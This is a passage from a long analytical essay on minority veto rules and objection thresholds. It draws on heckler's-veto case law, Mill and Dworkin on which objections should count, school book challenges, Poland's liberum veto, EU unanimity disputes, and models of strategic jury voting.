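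The legal scholar Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, argues that Schwartzberg has already conceded this point. She would replace supermajority rules with "complex majoritarianism", in which simple majorities decide, but only after public deliberation and delays. For example, an amendment might need two majority votes some time apart. Posner replies that this also favours the status quo, because preferences usually change between the two votes. He adds that almost all clubs, companies and charities use supermajority rules, although their members are free to choose others. He thinks they do so for stability and to stop temporary majorities from taking what belongs to minorities.

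Clubs' use of supermajority rules is good evidence that people find them useful, but the argument does not apply easily to a state. Club members accepted the rules when they joined and can leave if they come to dislike them, whereas most citizens never agreed to the laws they were born under and would find it hard to leave.

Posner is right that delay favours the status quo, but only for a limited time. Suppose 55% of voters want to change a law. If the change needs two majority votes four years apart, they succeed after four years as long as their support holds. If it needs 60%, they fail unless support grows. If support falls to 48% by the second vote, the law stays under either rule. A delay gives people time to plan and stops a short-lived majority, but it does not permanently protect a group that a settled majority wants to harm. That group would still need a veto or a right that courts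 will enforce.

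## Heckler's vetoes and whose objections should count

People can sometimes block an option without any formal power to do so. If a crowd threatens to riot unless a speaker leaves, and the police remove the speaker, the crowd has exercised a heckler's veto. In the legal sense, a heckler's veto occurs when a public authority silences a speaker because of other people's actual or expected hostility. In everyday use, the phrase also covers hecklers who shout a speaker down, or disrupt an event until the organisers cancel it, without help from the authorities.

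The legal scholar Harry Kalven introduced the idea of the heckler's veto in 1965 in *The Negro and the First Amendment*. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes his explanation in *Bible Believers v. Wayne County* (2015). He wrote that a law that lets officers stop a speech because the audience is angry gives sufficiently hostile hecklers "a veto power" over anyone they dislike. American courts have argued for decades about when an authority may give in to hecklers. Anyone designing a veto rule has a similar problem, because some people will object to an option out of hostility.

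### How American courts have treated hostile crowds

The first of the main cases is *Terminiello v. Chicago* (1949). Terminiello spoke to more than 800 people in a Chicago auditorium while about 1,000 protesters gathered outside. In his speech he attacked the protesters and various political and racial groups, and the police could not prevent several disturbances. The trial judge told the jury that speech could breach the peace if it merely stirred the public to anger or invited dispute. The jury convicted Terminiello, making him liable for a $100 fine, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The Court held that inviting dispute is one of the functions of free speech, and that a state may punish speech only when it is likely to cause a serious harm well beyond annoyance or unrest.

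The Court ruled only on the judge's instruction. As Chief Justice Vinson pointed out in dissent, it did not decide the harder question of whether violent opposition from the people outside, who did not hear the speech, could justify convicting the speaker.

Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Feiner v. New York* (1951), upheld a speaker's conviction even though the crowd had done much less. Irving Feiner, a student, stood on a box on a Syracuse street corner and urged 75 or 80 people, black and white, to attend a political meeting. He called the president and the mayor bums. Police officers testified that he told black people to rise up in arms for their rights, while other witnesses remembered him asking black and white people to go to the meeting arm in arm. Some people in the crowd pushed and muttered, and one man told the two officers there that he would pull Feiner off the box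 if they didn't. The officers told Feiner three times to stop and then arrested him, and a court sentenced him to 30 days.

The majority wrote that the state had punished Feiner for the reaction his speech "actually engendered", not for its content. It said that the ordinary murmurings of a hostile audience must not silence a speaker, but that Feiner had gone beyond persuasion to incite a riot. Justice Black dissented, writing that the police must make every reasonable effort to protect a lawful speaker before interfering with him, if necessary by arresting the man who had threatened Feiner. Black doubted that a riot was near, noting that the man had his wife and two small children with him. If Black was right about the facts, one hostile listener in a crowd of about eighty ended the speech.

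In several cases in the 1960s, the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of civil rights protesters who had faced hostile crowds. In one that the Sixth Circuit describes, 187 black students marched peacefully to the South Carolina state house while 200 to 300 white onlookers gathered around them, and the police arrested the students. In another, onlookers threw rocks and eggs at people marching in Chicago against the slow pace of school integration, and the police ordered the marchers to leave. Much of local opinion supported the hecklers in these cases, so giving in to them would have helped a majority silence a minority.

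Forsyth County, Georgia, was the site of a dispute over who should pay to protect speakers. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement*, recount that a black member of Atlanta's city council organised a civil rights march in the overwhelmingly white county in 1987. A much larger crowd of counter-demonstrators turned violent, and the police shut the march down. A second march soon afterwards needed more than 3,000 police officers and National Guard troops, which cost over $670,000. The county then started charging up to $1,000 a day for permits and let an official adjust the fee to the expected cost of keeping order.

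In 1989 the Nationalist Movement, a white supremacist group with an affiliate among the 1987 counter-demonstrators, applied to hold a rally against the Martin Luther King holiday. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, the county asked for $100, none of it for policing, and the group sued instead of paying. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the group by five votes to four in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992). The ordinance gave the official no clear standards for setting the fee. It also let the fee depend on how listeners would react, so unpopular speakers would pay more. Such a fee resembles a penalty in an optimisation problem more than a constraint, because hostility makes speaking more expensive without forbidding it, but the Court still found it unacceptable.

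The facts of *Bible Believers* are a harder test of this principle. In June 2012 a group of Christian evangelists walked through an Arab cultural festival in Dearborn, Michigan, with anti-Muslim signs and a severed pig's head on a spike. They told a crowd of teenagers that Islam's prophet was a paedophile and that their religion would send them to hell. Some of the teenagers threw bottles, eggs and milk crates, and the group's leader was cut on the face. County sheriff's officers told him he was a danger to public safety and that they would cite the group for disorderly conduct unless it left. More than a dozen officers then escorted the evangelists out.

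The Sixth Circuit held that the county had carried out a heckler's veto. The evangelists had not called for violence or insulted any particular individual, so the Constitution protected their speech, however offensive. The police could have arrested more of the people throwing things, put up a barrier, called for reinforcements or dispersed the whole crowd. Instead they cited one man for throwing a bottle and briefly detained three juveniles, although their plan for the festival listed 51 officers. On video, the crowd calmed down whenever officers appeared, even when four just rode past on horses.

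The court allowed officers to retreat if they face injury, and to remove a speaker as a last resort once they have made a genuine effort to control the crowd by other means. But the majority warned that an authority can nearly always describe a heckler's veto as protection for the speaker. The judges disagreed about whether the county had made enough effort, and only eight of the fifteen joined the court's opinion in full. The ruling binds only the states in the court's circuit. The Supreme Court's own position on ending speech because of a hostile crowd is unclear, according to Justia's legal reference page *Speech Plus*.

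### What an objection threshold adds to the heckler's power

A heckler's veto, unlike a minority veto rule, works only if someone in authority agrees to it. The sheriff's officers in Dearborn could have refused to remove the evangelists, so a court could review whether their choice was lawful and order the county to pay damages. An official who carries out a minority veto rule makes no such choice, so a court can review only whether the official counted the objections correctly.

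Hecklers' power also isn't proportional to their numbers. The evangelists' leader estimated that 200 children were throwing bottles. The festival drew more than 300,000 people over three days, so if attendance was spread evenly, the hostile group was about 0.2% of a day's visitors. Terminiello's opponents, by contrast, outnumbered his audience. Because the police respond to the trouble they expect, a few violent people can get a speaker removed where a thousand peaceful objectors would fail.

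An objection threshold that requires no reasons turns the heckler's informal power into a formal one. A value dam, for example, gives hatred of another group as much weight as a threat to the objector's own health. But the formal rule has two advantages over giving in to a crowd. One person making threats cannot meet a 10% threshold alone, and a group that does meet it doesn't need violence. The rule therefore gives objectors more reason to recruit others instead of resorting to violence.

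### Injury, offence and dislike

Suppose a town of 100 adults is deciding whether a Hindu temple may hold an evening festival with drums and a procession of painted statues, and any 10% of residents can veto the event. Twelve people object. Three live close by and start work before dawn, and the drumming would keep them awake. Four find the statues blasphemous. Five object only because they do not want Hindus in the town. If the town ignored those five, only seven objections would remain and the festival could go ahead. If it counted them, a rule that people defend as a protection for minorities would help five residents exclude a minority.

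The best-known filter for objections is the harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which allows society to coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill did not count disgust at what other people do as an injury. He thought a person's feeling for his own opinion and another's offense at his holding it were no more equal than an owner's wish to keep a purse and a thief's wish to take it. On this view, only the light sleepers' objection counts.

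However, Mill did not think every harm justifies interference. People who lose a job to a better candidate, or customers to a better shop, suffer a real loss, but he held that society should protect them only against force, fraud and treachery. The shopkeepers who each stood to lose £500 a year from a new road would meet the first part of his test, harm, but might still have no right to stop the road. So even if only objections based on harm counted, not all of them would justify a veto.

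Critics of Mill usually object that offence and injury are hard to separate. A person who faces abuse every time they visit a park may stop going, and so lose the use of it. Some patients in the implant study could not accept a tattoo for religious reasons, so if a tattoo were the only way to secure the device, they would have to go without that security. American law also recognises the overlap by denying protection to "fighting words", which can injure just by being spoken, although the Sixth Circuit applies the category only to insults aimed at a particular person. Mill himself accepted that society may ban some acts in public as offences against decency, even though it should tolerate them in private.

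Joel Feinberg, in *Offense to Others* (1985), tried to handle the overlap by weighing offence according to how intense and widespread it was, how easily people could avoid it, and how valuable the offending conduct was. The four residents who find the statues blasphemous could stay at home for one evening, so their objection would carry little weight. They would have a stronger case against a permanent statue outside their front doors. This approach is more sensible than a rule that all offence counts or none does, but it requires judging each case, which a percentage threshold is supposed to make unnecessary.

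In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, which are about what someone gets for themselves, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. In his example, healthy racists want a scarce medicine to go to white patients. If a government counts that preference, black patients lose the medicine because of what others think of them. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals. He also called it double counting, because each favoured patient benefits from both their own preference and other people's preferences on their behalf.

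For the temple festival, Dworkin's test gives the same result as Mill's for the people who would lose sleep and the people who dislike Hindus, but a different result for the four who find the statues blasphemous. Their preference is personal and counts if they don't want to see the statues, but it is external and doesn't count if they want nobody to worship them. A ballot doesn't show which of these a voter wants, and one person may well want both.

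The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that counting an external preference is not double counting, since each person still counts once. He was right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin's argument about equality still stands. It applies with more force to a veto than to the utilitarian sums Dworkin had in mind, because the temple-goers' enjoyment can outweigh five people's dislike in a sum, but no amount of enjoyment can do so under an objection threshold.

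A more serious difficulty is that external preferences are often generous. A sighted person who objects to a website that blind people cannot use has a preference about what others get. If blind people were 2% of the group, they would need such allies to reach a 10% veto threshold, and a rule that ignored all external preferences would leave them unable to block the website. Dworkin also conceded that personal and external preferences can be mixed. A white student who wants white classmates has a personal preference about his own company, but he has it because of a prejudice about other people. It seems better to reject objections that deny others equal standing than to reject all objections that concern others, though someone would then have to examine the reasons behind each objection.

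### Complaints about school library books

When one person can start a challenge to a book in an American school, a few people can file most of the challenges. For *Just 11 people filed most U.S. school book challenges last year* (2023), The Washington Post asked 153 school districts for every challenge they had received in the 2021–22 school year. Book Riot gives the total as 1,065 challenges, from 37 states. Eleven adults filed 60% of them, according to the Post's profile of one frequent challenger, *She challenges one school book a week. She says she'll never stop* (2023). That is an average of about 58 each.

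The challengers mostly describe their aim as protecting children. The woman in the profile had written 434 pages of objections, which said that one book normalised sex between teenagers and another read like a guide to rape. Another challenger told The Washington Post that Jesus Christ had given them a passion to protect children. The most common reason for complaints about books with lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or queer (LGBTQ) content was to keep sexual material away from children. The second most common was an explicit wish to stop children reading about LGBTQ lives, and 37% of the complaints about these books objected to the LGBTQ subject matter itself.

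Mill's principle allows objections that a book harms children, and Mill said his case for liberty did not extend to children anyway. Whether a given book does any harm is a question of fact. An objection to any mention of gay people is much closer to Dworkin's external preferences, especially when it comes from an adult whose own children will never see the book. The same person may sincerely hold both views, so counting complaint forms would not show which view prompted a complaint. LGBTQ books drew at most 3% of school challenges from the 2000s to the early 2010s, but 45.5% in 2022, according to figures the American Library Association gave the Post.

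Eleven people who file complaints might speak for thousands who agree with them but never fill in a form, or for hardly anyone else. A survey with an objection threshold would at least measure how many people object. In a district of 10,000 adults, a 5% threshold would require 500 objectors. An authority that counts complaints instead of people can mistake eleven determined adults for more than 600 objectors.

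Later figures point towards organised campaigns. *Challenges to Books in Public Schools Aren't Slowing Down* (Pendharkar, 2023) reported a further 20% rise in the library association's preliminary count for 2023. The association attributed 72% of the demands it recorded in school and public libraries in 2024 to pressure groups and to officials such as board members and administrators, and only 16% to parents. The association relies partly on reports from librarians, while the Post requested the districts' own records, so the difference between their figures does not measure a trend.

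Most challenges did not permanently remove a book. In a later analysis of nearly 900 objections, The Washington Post found that schools returned 49% of the challenged titles to the shelves, restricted 17%, for example by requiring a parent's permission, and permanently removed 16%. If each objection had worked as a veto, schools would have removed all of the books, so review by school officials made a large difference. The figures don't show whether the officials chose the right books. They also leave out books that a librarian never bought for fear of a complaint, which would be a heckler's veto too.

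On social platforms, people can file many complaints more easily and hide who is making them. In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that filed false reports against activists and other critics of the government. Members sent hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints about a target. Some set up fake accounts in a target's name and then reported the real account as the fake. Because a complaint on Facebook has to allege some breach of the rules, the network gave false reasons.

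### Reasons, standing and review

The most direct fix is to count only objections that give an acceptable reason. The town could then disregard anyone who wrote that they did not want Hindus there. But people soon learn which reasons work, and those five residents could write that the drums would keep them awake. Such strategic objections are hard to detect when the reason is true of somebody else. The requirement also favours people who write well, and it may force others to reveal an illness or a past assault to strangers. Most awkwardly, someone has to decide which reasons are acceptable. If the majority decides, it may dismiss a religious objection that it doesn't share, which the veto was supposed to prevent.

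Another repair is to limit standing, the right to object, to people whom the decision affects. Florida partly did this in 2024 by limiting residents without a child in the local schools to one book objection a month. Such a limit reduces the influence of people who file dozens of complaints, but a broad test of standing would exclude few of them. Currier's *Students hated 'To Kill a Mockingbird.' Their teachers tried to dump it* (2023) quotes the Post's finding that most book challenges came from parents or residents. A narrow test excludes more people, but it also shuts out advocates for those who cannot easily object themselves, including children.

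Limiting standing also changes the percentage who object, because it can shrink the whole group as well as the number of objectors. If the town counts only the three light sleepers' objections but still divides by 100 adults, 3% object and the festival goes ahead. If it gives standing only to the 20 people within earshot, the same three are 15% and can block the festival. If it then adds the temple's 25 worshippers, whom the decision plainly affects, the three are 6.7% and the festival goes ahead. A filter that the town adopted to weaken bad objections can therefore give a few neighbours a veto they did not have before.

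Value sensitive design makes this problem worse, because its indirect stakeholders could in theory include everyone alive. Two people are enough to reach 5% of a 24-person workshop, but it would take about 400 million to reach 5% of the world's population. A threshold of "5% of stakeholders" therefore means little until someone decides who counts as a stakeholder, and whoever decides that may also determine the result.

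Being affected is also a poor guide to who deserves a veto. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* describes hypothetical software that helps judges with sentencing by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison is a stakeholder under the standard definition, since software that overestimates the risk would send more people to prison and bring in more money. The paper concludes that the definition needs a way to separate moral obligations from financial claims. The filters discussed above do not provide one. An accurate program would cause the owner a real loss, and the wish to avoid that loss is a personal preference, so the owner's objection would pass Dworkin's test and the first part of Mill's. To exclude the owner, the designers would have to judge that nobody is morally entitled to profit from wrongful imprisonment. They could not replace that judgment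 about the interest itself with a measure of how strongly the owner objects.

The remaining fix is to have a third party review objections before they take effect. A reviewer can compare the stated reason with the facts, notice that one person has filed 58 complaints, and weigh the loss to everyone else. School book reviews do this, but they take a lot of work. Natanson (2023), in *Half of challenged books return to schools. LGBTQ books are banned most*, reports that employees spent months defending titles and many librarians found the work mentally and physically exhausting. Someone who files a complaint in an hour can create weeks of work for other people, so a determined objector can wear an institution down even while losing most cases. Courts are even slower. The evangelists in Dearborn waited more than three years for their ruling, and first lost before a trial judge and a panel of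 three appeal judges.

If a reviewer can reject an objection, the minority has a right to a hearing rather than the power to block. A hearing may be enough when the reviewer is independent and the minority can appeal to a recognised right, but it is worth much less when the majority appoints the reviewer. An objection may also take effect while the review is under way. A Florida law of 2023 required schools to take a book off the shelves within five school days of an objection to its sexual content, and to keep it off until they had settled the matter. A single objector could therefore remove a book for as long as the review lasted, even if the reviewers eventually found nothing wrong with it.

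## Strategic objection, holdouts and bought vetoes

A strategic objection is one that someone makes or exaggerates for gain, even though they could accept the option. The objector may be exaggerating a mild dislike, holding out for a concession or selling a veto to an outsider. People also keep quiet about options they cannot accept. These behaviours depend on different knowledge and carry different risks, so a rule that discourages one may do nothing about the others.

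### What an objector has to know, and what a false objection costs

Exaggerating an objection takes the least knowledge. Suppose a participant in the cardiac-implant workshop mildly prefers the proximity equipment to the wristband. He can help remove the wristband by writing that he strongly objects to it, and he needs only a rough idea of which option is ahead and which would replace it. On an anonymous questionnaire, the lie can leave him worse off only if he has misjudged the replacement. If too few others object, the wristband stays and he is no worse off.

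A holdout, someone who withholds consent to win a concession, has to know that the others cannot go ahead without him and roughly how much they stand to gain. If he carries out his threat and the deal collapses, he loses his own share of it. So he is often bluffing, and the others have to guess whether he is.

To sell a veto, a member needs a buyer who would lose from the proposal and a way to prove that he cast the veto. A secret ballot makes this hard to prove. The seller also gives up whatever he would have gained from the proposal, and risks punishment if anyone finds out about the sale.

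The price of blocking a proposal depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose a proposal would bring each of ten members a gain of 10 and cost an outsider 30. Under unanimity, the outsider can buy one veto for slightly more than 10. Under simple majority, it takes five opponents to stop the proposal, so the outsider would have to pay more than 50 and would do better to accept the loss. But majority rule is also vulnerable to bribery. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó pointed out in 2007 that a buyer who can see the votes may offer a large payment only to members whose votes prove decisive. Here the outsider could promise each member 11 for a decisive vote against the proposal and 1 for any other vote against it. Each member then does better by voting against, whatever the others do. Since all ten vote against, no single vote is decisive, and the outsider pays 10 in total.

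Strategic silence takes the most knowledge, because a person has to predict how everyone else will judge all the remaining options. A provider might find the wristband unacceptable but not object to it if she expects the group to choose the criticality-aware implant instead, which she fears even more. If she is wrong, she ends up with something she could have helped to block. People may also stay silent in return for a favour, or to save a veto for later if they have only a few. A count of objections can therefore be too low as well as too high.

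### Ten consents and one project

Suppose a project is worth 100 in total to ten people and needs all of them to consent. An equal split would give each person 10. If each asks for 15, the demands add up to 150 and the project fails, even though nobody opposed it.

One person can reasonably insist on 15, because the other nine can still share 85, or about 9.4 each, which is much better than nothing. But all ten can reason this way, and if they all insist on 15, their demands total 150 when there is only 100 to share.

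A simple model gives an idea of how often such bargaining fails. Each of the ten people privately writes down a demand of either 8 or 15. The project goes ahead if the demands total no more than 100, and an organiser keeps anything left over. Two people can ask for 15, since the total is then 94, but a third brings it to 101. Asking for 15 is therefore the better choice for someone who expects the others to be modest, but not for someone who expects several of them to be greedy. If the ten cannot coordinate, the two demands yield the same average return when each person asks for 15 about 23% of the time. The project then fails about 41% of the time, and each person receives 5.3 on average.

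Requiring fewer consents helps a great deal. If any eight of the ten are enough, the organiser can pass over the two people who ask for the most, and the project survives even if seven of the ten ask for 15. Asking for 15 also becomes riskier, because anyone the organiser passes over gets nothing. But the organiser cannot tell whether someone asking for 15 is bluffing or would lose a home that is worth more to her than to any buyer, and a lower requirement takes bargaining power away from both kinds of people. Governments that buy land for roads face the same problem, and many compel the sale and let a court set the price.

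### The liberum veto

From the middle of the seventeenth century, the liberum veto (Latin for "free veto") let any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, end a session by declaring that he did not allow it. His objection also voided every act the session had already passed. Unlike ten people bargaining over a project they all want, the deputies might not have wanted the session to succeed.

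The veto's justification was the equality of nobles. Each deputy represented a regional assembly of nobles and answered to it for the Sejm's decisions. Passing a law against even one region's will seemed to treat its nobles as inferior to the rest.

The rule was much milder at first. Other deputies often persuaded or frightened an objector into withdrawing, and an objection that was not withdrawn blocked only the law in question. In 1611, for example, some resolutions failed while others passed. Later, deputies began to treat all the acts of a session as a whole, so an objection to one blocked them all.

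Władysław Siciński, the deputy traditionally blamed, used the veto in 1652 only to block an extension of the session beyond its time limit. In 1669 another deputy, Adam Olizar, broke up a session before it had finished deliberating. In 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had even elected its presiding officer.

About 150 sessions met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 passed no legislation. Failures became more frequent towards the end. Only 8 of the 18 sessions under Augustus II, who died in 1733, passed any laws, and only one session did in the following thirty years.

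Russia and Prussia did not want a stronger neighbour, so they bribed Polish deputies to veto reforms. They needed only one willing deputy, and the bribe had to cover only that deputy's small share of the country's loss.

The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a league whose parliament decided by majority. Reforms in 1764–1766 also introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters, but conservatives with foreign support defended the veto, notably in the Cardinal Laws of 1768. The Constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto, and no single deputy could block it because a confederated session adopted it. Two years later, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, another confederated session undid the constitution and ratified the second partition of the country. The third partition ended the state in 1795.

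Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the veto. The political scientist Grzegorz Ekiert holds that the veto led to anarchy, left the country open to invasion and ultimately caused its collapse. Others regard it as more a symptom of decline than a cause. Robert Frost, in *After the Deluge* (1993), puts much of the blame for failed reform in the mid-seventeenth century on the court's plan to have a successor elected while the king was still alive, which made nobles fear a hereditary monarchy. On this view, deputies blocked legislation because they no longer trusted the people proposing it. Dalibor Roháč, another political scientist, argues that the veto also restrained kings and helped make religious tolerance normal in Poland while religious hatred was devastating other parts of Europe.

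The figures partly support the sceptics. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of the 53 failed sessions to the veto, so the other 21 failed for other reasons. Majority voting also did not save the country in 1793, when foreign powers could put pressure on a whole parliament. But these powers had spent money and effort for decades to keep the veto, which is good evidence that it was useful to them. Most plausibly, distrust and foreign interference would have weakened the Commonwealth under any rule, and the veto made both much easier to exploit.

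### Unanimity as leverage in the European Union

The European Union decides foreign policy by unanimity, so any one of its 27 governments can block a decision. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister for 16 years until he lost power in April 2026, regularly used the veto to win concessions.

In December 2023 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, threatened to block both membership talks with Ukraine and a €50 billion aid package for it. The day before EU leaders met, the European Commission released about €10 billion in funds for Hungary that it had frozen. Orbán then left the room while the other leaders approved the talks, but he held up the aid until February 2024. The timing suggests a bargain but doesn't prove one, since the Commission maintained that Hungary had earned the money by reforming its courts.

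Early in 2026, Orbán blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that EU leaders, including him, had already approved. According to Mediafax's *Adio, Veto! România și alte 10 state vor o revoluție*, the reason was an unrelated dispute with Kyiv over the Druzhba oil pipeline. This looks like a holdout, since the pipeline dispute did not make the loan itself any less acceptable. But Orbán had long opposed aid to Ukraine, and an objector can have both sincere and strategic reasons.

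On 1 September 2026, Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* reported that 11 governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, wanted to explore a move to qualified majority voting. The Insider's *Ряд стран ЕС потребовали отказаться от права вето при принятии решений* reported that they also asked governments not to tie foreign policy to matters with no substantial connection to it, and to abstain instead of blocking. Under "constructive abstention", a government lets a decision pass without having to apply it. Petar Tanev, an expert on European politics, told The Insider that the aim was to stop the veto from serving as "diplomatic currency".

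A qualified majority rule also lets a minority veto decisions. In its usual form, the EU's rule requires the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, and at least four states must join to block a decision. Replacing unanimity with this rule would therefore raise the number of objectors needed from one to four or more. A single government could no longer hold out, and an outside power would have to influence several governments to stop a decision.

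The main argument for keeping unanimity is that small states need it. Mediafax reports that small states see the veto as a last resort against larger members, and that none of the Baltic states signed the letter. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) argues that abstention is no substitute for a government's right to refuse a common position. This is a serious point, because a common position commits the whole Union even if one member abstains. A small state with a vital interest and no allies would lose its protection under qualified majority voting, just as a 10% threshold does not protect a 6% minority.

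The veto is hard to reform in practice because any government can veto the reform. The EU treaties contain a "passerelle clause", which lets governments switch from unanimity to a qualified majority without rewriting the treaties, but they must agree to the switch unanimously. A government that benefits from its veto can refuse, or demand large concessions for giving it up.

At the end of September, ForUA's *ЄС готується зламати право вето під час голосування* (2026) reported that the Commission was preparing a plan for wider use of passerelle clauses, ahead of a possible enlargement to more than 30 members. Another proposal would leave present members' vetoes untouched but put new members on probation for ten years, during which the EU could suspend their voting rights if they obstructed its decisions. Sözcü's *Avrupa Birliği kuralları değiştirdi* names Montenegro as the first country this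 proposal would cover, and reports that some governments worry about creating second-class members.

Orbán's departure did not produce unanimity. TASS, the Russian state agency, reports in *EU summit fails to approve additional 45-billion-euro financial aid to Kiev* that 24 governments supported a further €45 billion loan to Ukraine in late November, three did not, and the leaders put the question off until December. Germany has proposed that all 27 governments agree once, as part of the EU budget for 2028–2034, to let a qualified majority approve later loans, according to UA.News' *Germany Proposes That the EU Change the Rules for Approving New Loans*. This would reduce many possible vetoes to one, but that one would be very valuable because a government could use it to hold up the whole budget.

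### Why a juror might vote against her own evidence

Choosing not to use a veto for strategic reasons can be harmful even when nobody wants a concession. In many criminal courts all twelve jurors must agree to convict, so each can veto a conviction. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that this rule can fail to protect the innocent if jurors reason carefully about when their votes matter. The usual defence of the rule is that it does protect them, because one doubtful juror is enough to stop a mistake.

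In a simple example, three jurors each form a private impression of the evidence, which is correct 70% of the time. Before they see the evidence, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The defendant goes free unless all three vote to convict. One juror's impression is that the defendant is innocent.

1. Her vote makes a difference only if the other two both vote to convict. Otherwise the defendant goes free whatever she does.
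2. If the other two vote according to their own impressions, then in that case both of them think the defendant guilty.
3. Two impressions of guilt and one of innocence make the probability of guilt 70%.
4. If she is willing to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, she should therefore vote to convict, against her own evidence.

With twelve jurors, a juror has a much stronger reason to vote to convict despite an impression of innocence, because her vote matters only if the eleven others vote to convict. But if every juror ignored her own impression, the votes would carry no information and step 2 would fail. In the model's equilibrium, jurors with an impression of innocence therefore vote to convict some of the time. With the figures above, they do so 82% of the time, and the jury convicts 21% of innocent defendants. If all jurors voted according to their impressions, it would convict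 fewer than one in a million.

The table applies the model to three juries of twelve. For comparison, it also shows results for a less demanding rule that gives jurors no reason to vote against their impressions.

| Impressions correct | Certainty needed to convict | Votes to convict | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 12 of 12 | 21% | 48% |
| 70% | 50% | 7 of 12 | 4% | 12% |
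| 70% | 90% | 12 of 12 | 0.5% | 86% |
| 70% | 90% | 8 of 12 | 0.9% | 28% |
| 80% | 90% | 12 of 12 | 0.7% | 65% |
| 80% | 90% | 7 of 12 | 0.4% | 2% |

Unanimity convicts more innocent people in the first and third of these juries, but not in the second. So it can increase wrongful convictions, but whether it does depends on the numbers. It also acquits far more guilty defendants in all three, and in the second jury that increase is very large compared with the small gain in protection for the innocent.

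Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote this way. They replaced the trial with two jars, a red jar with seven red balls and three blue, which stood for conviction, and a blue jar with the reverse. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from a jar and then voted on which jar it came from. They varied the size of the group (three or six), whether a verdict for the red jar required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group took a non-binding straw vote first.

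Under unanimity without a straw vote, the model predicts that people who see a blue ball will vote for red 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The participants did so about 36% and 48% of the time, so they voted strategically, and more often in larger groups, as predicted.

The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. Unanimity led to fewer wrongful "convictions" than majority rule, contrary to what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had argued. One reason is that requiring a unanimous verdict multiplies the effect of small differences in individual behaviour. In a group of six, the predicted 65% gives a wrongful conviction rate of 19%. The observed 48% would lower it to about 7%, even if everyone who saw a red ball voted for red. The experiment is good evidence that people sometimes waive a veto for strategic reasons, but not that unanimity leads to more wrongful convictions.

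Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that the model leaves out two features of real trials. One is the mistrial. In many courts a jury that cannot agree does not acquit, and the prosecutor can try the defendant again. A juror's vote then matters both when all the others vote to convict and when all the others vote to acquit. In the three-juror example, a juror with an impression of innocence has a 21% chance of facing two votes to convict and a 37% chance of facing two votes to acquit. In the second, more likely case, voting to convict would turn a probably correct acquittal into a mistrial. She does better to vote according to her impression, even if she thinks a mistrial is almost as good as a correct verdict.

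The other feature is discussion. If jurors first tell one another what they think, they can all judge the same evidence without having to guess what the others' votes mean. Straw votes had a similar effect in the laboratory, where most participants reported the colour they had seen. Coughlan found that, with either feature added, unanimity can avoid mistakes better than other rules.

This works best when jurors want the same thing. A juror who needs to be 95% certain may hide evidence of guilt from colleagues who would convict at 60%. In Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen doubts that unanimity promotes discussion as well as some people have thought. Coughlan's reply is still convincing for real juries, which do deliberate, but it is much less reassuring for an anonymous survey with an objection threshold, where people answer separately and nobody can ask them why.

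### Majority rules can be manipulated too

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that nearly every voting rule, not just a veto, sometimes rewards false answers. Their theorem covers rules that don't use chance, let voters rank the options in any order, and choose one winner from at least three options, each of which can win. Any such rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

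Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by not voting for their first choice. Suppose 45 voters prefer A, 35 prefer B and 20 prefer C, and the option with the most votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, A wins. But if C's 20 supporters prefer B to A, they can vote for B instead, and B wins by 55 to 45.

Under majority rule between only two options, a voter can never gain by voting for the one they like less. The same is true of a veto over one proposal with a fixed default, if each person states only which of the two they prefer. People have a reason to exaggerate when the rule counts only strong objections, because someone with a mild dislike has to overstate it to be counted. Bargaining and bribery give people a reason to misstate their preferences even with two options, because money or favours add further outcomes.

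The theorem does not show that all rules are equally easy to manipulate. The 20 supporters of C had to act together and know that B was ahead of C, whereas under unanimity one person can block a proposal alone. A fair comparison therefore depends on how many people must misreport, how much they must know and what they risk. With a low objection threshold, manipulation usually takes few people, little knowledge and little risk.

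### Making an objection cost something

If false objections are common because people lose nothing by making them, an obvious remedy is to limit the number of vetoes each person has. Suppose each member of a group may use two vetoes over a series of ten decisions. Someone who vetoes a proposal they mildly dislike has one fewer veto left for a serious threat, so members have a reason not to exaggerate.

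But if a minority has a fixed budget of two vetoes, a skilful chair can put forward two outrageous proposals to use them up, then pass the one that mattered. A group that faces five serious threats can stop only two, while people with nothing to fear may use their spare vetoes on minor matters at the end. A budget also doesn't prevent anyone from holding out or selling a veto, and scarcity may even raise the price.

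The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005. Each person receives one vote for every decision and can save votes to cast several at once later. The side with more votes wins. In the earlier example, 90 residents wanted a new road and ten shopkeepers opposed it. If the road is the last of ten decisions, each shopkeeper can save up ten votes. Together they can then cast 100 votes and defeat the 90 residents, if each resident casts only one. To do this, the shopkeepers must give up their say in the other nine decisions, which is some evidence that they really care about the road.

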